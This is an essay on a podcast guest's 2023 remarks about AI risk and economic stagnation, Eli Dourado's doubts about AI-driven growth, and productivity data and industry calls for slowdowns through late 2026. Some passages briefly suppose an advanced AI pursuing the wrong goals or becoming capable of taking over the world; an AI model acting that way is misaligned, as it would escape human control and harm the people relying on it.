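Venkatesh had a more practical connection with dangerous machines, as a software engineer at the defence technology company Anduril. According to Narratives, his episode was about robotics, AI and philosophy. A few weeks earlier, he had explained how to build drones in *Drone Engineering with Abhay Venkatesh* (2021), an episode of the podcast Software at Scale. The subjects included simulation, testing and software invariants, which are conditions that must always hold while a program runs. An invariant for a drone might be that it never flies above a certain height.

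Engineers can write down and check a rule like that, but they have no such rule for whether a language model's advice is sound, which is one reason alignment is hard. This difference had become relevant to Venkatesh's own work by the time of a later interview, *The World Is Not Infinite Resolution*, when he was helping to set up a team at Anduril to deploy language models in defence.

Jeremy Hadfield's episode, "Existential Risks, Nietzsche and Degrowth", came out on 20 March 2023, six days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Degrowth is the idea that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less, mainly to protect the environment. A shrinking economy would have less money for computer chips and research laboratories, which might appeal to someone who fears AI, but it would also have less for vaccines and alignment research. A country that chose degrowth also couldn't stop others from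 building the same systems. Limits on the largest AI training runs would slow the dangerous work directly, without making people poorer in every other way.

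## What does Jarvis himself think about AI risk?

Jarvis stated his view of AI risk most plainly in February 2023, a month before Hadfield's episode, when Eli Dourado returned to the show to discuss his essay doubting that AI would do much for economic growth. In the transcript, *Eli Dourado*, Jarvis is more worried about stagnation than about AI, and a little impatient with people who worry more about AI.

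### Two apocalypses

Jarvis told Dourado that one of his big worries was the alignment community. He thought large language models were one of the few areas where the economy was still producing anything new, and he disliked the "Luddite sentiment" that somebody had to stop them. He feared the "stagnation Apocalypse", which he thought was already here, much more than "this somewhat more imaginary alignment problem".

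He compared the alarm about AI to the Book of Revelation and to a kind of Protestantism whose name the transcription software garbled. He probably meant premillennialism, whose followers expect the world to get worse until Christ returns and rules for a thousand years.

But Jarvis wanted alignment researchers to keep working. He said people should be thinking about the problem, and objected only to slowing progress because of it. In the transcript he opposes stopping the brakes, but everything around that phrase suggests he meant applying them.

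The comparison with religion came partly from people Jarvis had met. He had visited Berkeley, a centre of the rationalist community, which grew up around blogs about clear thinking and has worried about AI for longer than almost anyone. At a house party there, a well-known rationalist blogger told him that AI systems were so powerful they would kill everyone within ten years. The blogger was also not saving for retirement (the transcript has "saying", presumably an error). Jarvis was struck by how far this was from Dourado's view. He thought Dourado was right and that AI was not quite that powerful yet.

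Jarvis's main fear about AI was that it would disappoint. He had used ChatGPT to finish a couple of conference submissions in about 15 minutes, which he had expected to take a full day. Yet he also asked whether it was more of a parlour trick than people wanted to believe. Dourado had tried it a few times and hadn't found it compelling, which Jarvis called "really worrisome". If the most exciting technology around turned out to be of little use, he said, the economy might be in worse trouble than even the pessimists thought.

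At the end of the interview, Jarvis praised Dourado for working on a neglected problem, and one of the most important. Longtermists describe existential risk in much the same way.

These remarks take up a few minutes of a 22-minute episode recorded within about three months of ChatGPT's release. ValueBase, which Altman's fund backed that year, was already in business, but Jarvis had worried about stagnation for much longer. He doesn't seem to have publicly revised his view of AI risk since. His interview on The Deep End that June was about land, Georgism and raising money, according to its description. The view is best treated as his opinion in early 2023.

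### Why Dourado expected so little growth

Dourado described his job as getting total factor productivity growth back to at least 2% a year. He set out his doubts about AI in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the essay that prompted the episode. A technology has to improve some very large industries before the whole economy grows faster, so he looked at housing, energy, transport and health. He thought cleverer software wouldn't remove the main obstacle in any of them.

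Local land-use rules are the biggest factor in what a home costs in a big city. A company can design a better solar farm on a computer, but it then faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. American law had banned supersonic flight over land for 50 years. AI might help discover drugs, but somebody still has to test them, and Dourado cited a report that the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient.

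He had been too hopeful about one of these industries before, when he expected the internet to undercut estate agents. In 2023, they still took nearly 6% of the sale price of most American homes.

Media was different, because publishing a newsletter doesn't require an environmental impact statement. Dourado was sure AI would transform it. He told Jarvis the change would feel massive to people like the two of them, who spend much of the day in front of a screen, but media makes up only about 2% of GDP.

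The 2% matters because it limits how much AI can add to national output by improving that industry. Suppose AI makes an industry of that size 50% more productive. National output then rises once, by about 1%. If the change takes five years, growth is about 0.2 percentage points higher in each of them and then returns to its old rate. Dourado wanted at least 2% every year. In an industry ten times as large, a productivity gain of only 5% would add the same 1% to output.

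Academic forecasts rest on similar arithmetic. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula for AI's effect on total factor productivity, but they reach very different conclusions because they put different numbers into it. Dourado's conclusion likewise depends on his assumption that AI will transform media and do much less elsewhere.

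It also depends on small industries staying small. According to a comment on *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, posted on the rationalist forum LessWrong, if the semiconductor industry grew by 30% a year, it could become the main driver of faster growth by about 2040, even if Dourado's four industries stagnated. At 100% a year, it would do so by about 2030. These rates aren't forecasts, but the calculation shows that an industry's current share of GDP doesn't limit how much it can eventually contribute to growth.

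### Layoffs and the lesson of the web

To judge whether AI was making companies more productive, Dourado wanted to know when the layoffs would start. Word processors, for example, had eliminated typing pools. He thought the automatic meeting summaries Microsoft had just announced for Teams might be useful, but a company gains little if it keeps all its staff and gives them more to read.

He was just as sceptical about using AI to fill in forms. One person uses it to expand a few facts into a long application and someone else uses it to condense the application again, when they would do better to exchange the facts.

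The layoff test is too strict. Productivity is output divided by the work that goes into it, so it also rises when a company keeps all its workers and produces more. But Dourado was right that saving time isn't enough, because Jarvis's quarter of an hour raised national output only if he did something useful with the rest of the day.

When Jarvis asked why clever people disagreed so much about AI, Dourado answered that he was a little older than many of the enthusiasts and had "been burned before". He got on the web as a teenager and was sure it would change the world. It did, but he thought it hadn't produced much economic growth. In his essay he quoted the economist Robert Solow, who joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

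This understates the web's effect on growth. Broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Frey's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) notes that output per hour rose by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and then the boom faded. Dourado knew about the boom but suggested that its real cause was the opening of China's economy. That fits the dates poorly, since the boom began around 1995 and China didn't join the World Trade Organization until the end of 2001.

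Still, a roughly ten-year boom is very different from permanently faster growth. The web is a reasonable precedent for expecting a temporary gain from AI, but not for expecting almost no gain.

Dourado admitted that he could be wrong. In the late 1990s he watched a clip of a surfer over a dial-up connection, at about one frame per second, and decided that online video would never work. But he pointed out that he would have been right if he had said only that it would never do much for economic growth.

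### Chatbots in the culture war

Dourado agreed with Jarvis about alignment. He also worried that if companies try to make sure their models never say anything offensive, people will fight over what counts as offensive and who decides, as they already do with Twitter and Facebook. Jarvis imagined political fights over ChatGPT's opinion of Joe Biden or Ron DeSantis, which he found a bizarre thing to worry about.

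Dourado wanted "credibly neutral" models, which people on all sides could trust not to favour their opponents. He thought open-source models might meet this standard, especially if people could run them on their own devices. Supporters might raise the money to train one, or split the training across many computers.

He was right about the fight. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

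Even an open model that nobody moderates has leanings, which it picks up from the text its developers chose and from the people who rated its answers. But openness lets users who dislike those leanings retrain the model or switch to another.

Moderation is also a different problem from alignment, which is what frightened the blogger in Berkeley. A company can decide what its chatbot may say about politicians without knowing how to stop a much more capable system from pursuing the wrong goals. Voters may come to see all safety work as censorship. That would be a good reason to keep moderation and alignment separate, but it wouldn't be evidence that the alignment problem is imaginary.

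### Does the comparison with religion work?

People have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, which is a reason to ask for good evidence. But a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be true. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities with fire from the sky, as in the Bible, and the resemblance doesn't make them harmless. The case for AI risk depends on whether developers can control very capable systems, and a comparison with Protestants is irrelevant to that.

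The comparison does weaken the evidence from how many people in a close community are worried, because they may adopt a belief when their friends hold it. Ten worried people at a Berkeley party are not much stronger evidence than one. But Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers showed that the worry had spread well beyond Berkeley by then. Most of the blogger's ten years also remain, so nobody can yet count that prediction as a failure.

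Optimists also predict a paradise, in which AI provides luxury for everyone. Dourado mocked the idea that people can sit back and wait for it. If resembling a religion counted against a forecast, it would count against this one too. Jarvis himself used religious language when he called stagnation an apocalypse.

### Would a slowdown cost much?

Jarvis's practical position is more moderate than his language. He wanted alignment work to continue without a halt to AI development. Much of it can, because researchers can test models, look inside them and improve their training while companies build new ones. But if capabilities improve faster than the safety work, somebody has to decide whether to wait. Jarvis didn't tell Dourado what evidence would persuade him to wait.

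His argument against slowing down is also hard to reconcile with Dourado's. Jarvis said that a slowdown would sacrifice one of the economy's few sources of innovation, but Dourado said that language models would probably have a minimal effect on the big industries. If Dourado is right, pausing them would reduce growth very little. In the made-up media example, stopping the whole revolution would mean forgoing 1% of output.

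A defender of Jarvis could reply that AI would be worth far more if governments removed the other obstacles. Dourado thought it could bring huge benefits in medicine, for example, although he expected the best uses to be illegal for some time. If the reply is right, a slowdown would again sacrifice a lot, but the reply depends on AI being more powerful than the two of them assumed.

Slow growth doesn't show that AI is safe, either. Soon after Dourado published his essay, Verinia (2023), in *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, accepted most of it and concluded that if rules and bad policy hold back the economic uses of AI, it may not change the economy much until it is capable of taking over the world. Planning rules that can stop a company from building a power line don't stop a criminal from using a model to break into a computer. People who rely on growth figures for a warning might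 not get one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case against drastic measures in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI a "normal technology", like electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, which would give people time to adapt. They say drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology, and they would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse.

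They also have a kinder explanation for the slowness that Dourado blamed on sabotage, which is that some of the caution in medicine keeps out unreliable products. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor usually suspects an infection.

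Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger than Jarvis's because it gives a reason to think people will keep control. But it holds only if the danger comes from slow, ordinary use. A system that could do catastrophic harm in the hands of its first few users wouldn't have to spread through the economy to be dangerous.

### What had happened by late 2026

Jarvis had asked Dourado how people would see the excitement about language models in five years, in early 2028. With a little over a year to go, Dourado looks mostly right about the economy. American output per hour rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It rose 1.9% the year before, according to the preliminary estimate in the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Both figures are well below the 3% a year of the computer boom.

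Output per hour measures labour productivity, whereas Dourado wants to raise total factor productivity. Labour productivity goes up when companies give each worker more equipment, even if nobody has found a better way to work, and American companies have been spending enormous sums on data centres.

Figures for a single quarter can mislead in either direction. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% for businesses outside farming, but only 0.3% for manufacturing. The contrast is consistent with Dourado's view that physical industries are the hard part, though three months of data can't establish it. Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how intensively people and machines are used. That measure grew by just 0.2% over 2025.

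Even the modest pickup in productivity in recent years may owe little to AI. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and its effects on jobs are small and mixed. But the four economists think large and lasting gains are likely.

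Other economists expect more growth than Dourado did, including some who think the AI companies exaggerate. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) calls growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggests 4–5% as a reasonable guess, which would end the great stagnation in a rich country. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios up to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the most extreme, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. This range is wide enough to include both Dourado's view and the views he was arguing against.

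Dourado was too pessimistic about the technology itself, and Jarvis's suspicion that it was a parlour trick has also proved wrong. Dourado expected models to keep getting better, but he doubted that a system trained to predict the average next word could produce anything far above average. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had a million-dollar prize. Carollo and colleagues cite it as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

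The heads of the AI companies now voice the worry that Jarvis had heard at a house party. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Axios reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. On 30 November, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

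Jarvis's word "Luddite" fits these people badly, since they are spending fortunes to build the technology. They also aren't asking for a complete stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei opposed a general pause and suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Someone who shares Jarvis's fear of stagnation could accept a delay that short.

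The executives' support doesn't prove the danger is real. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. That is a fair suspicion about any industry that asks for regulation. But the executives also have a lot to lose from a slowdown, and they know more than most people about what their unreleased models can do.
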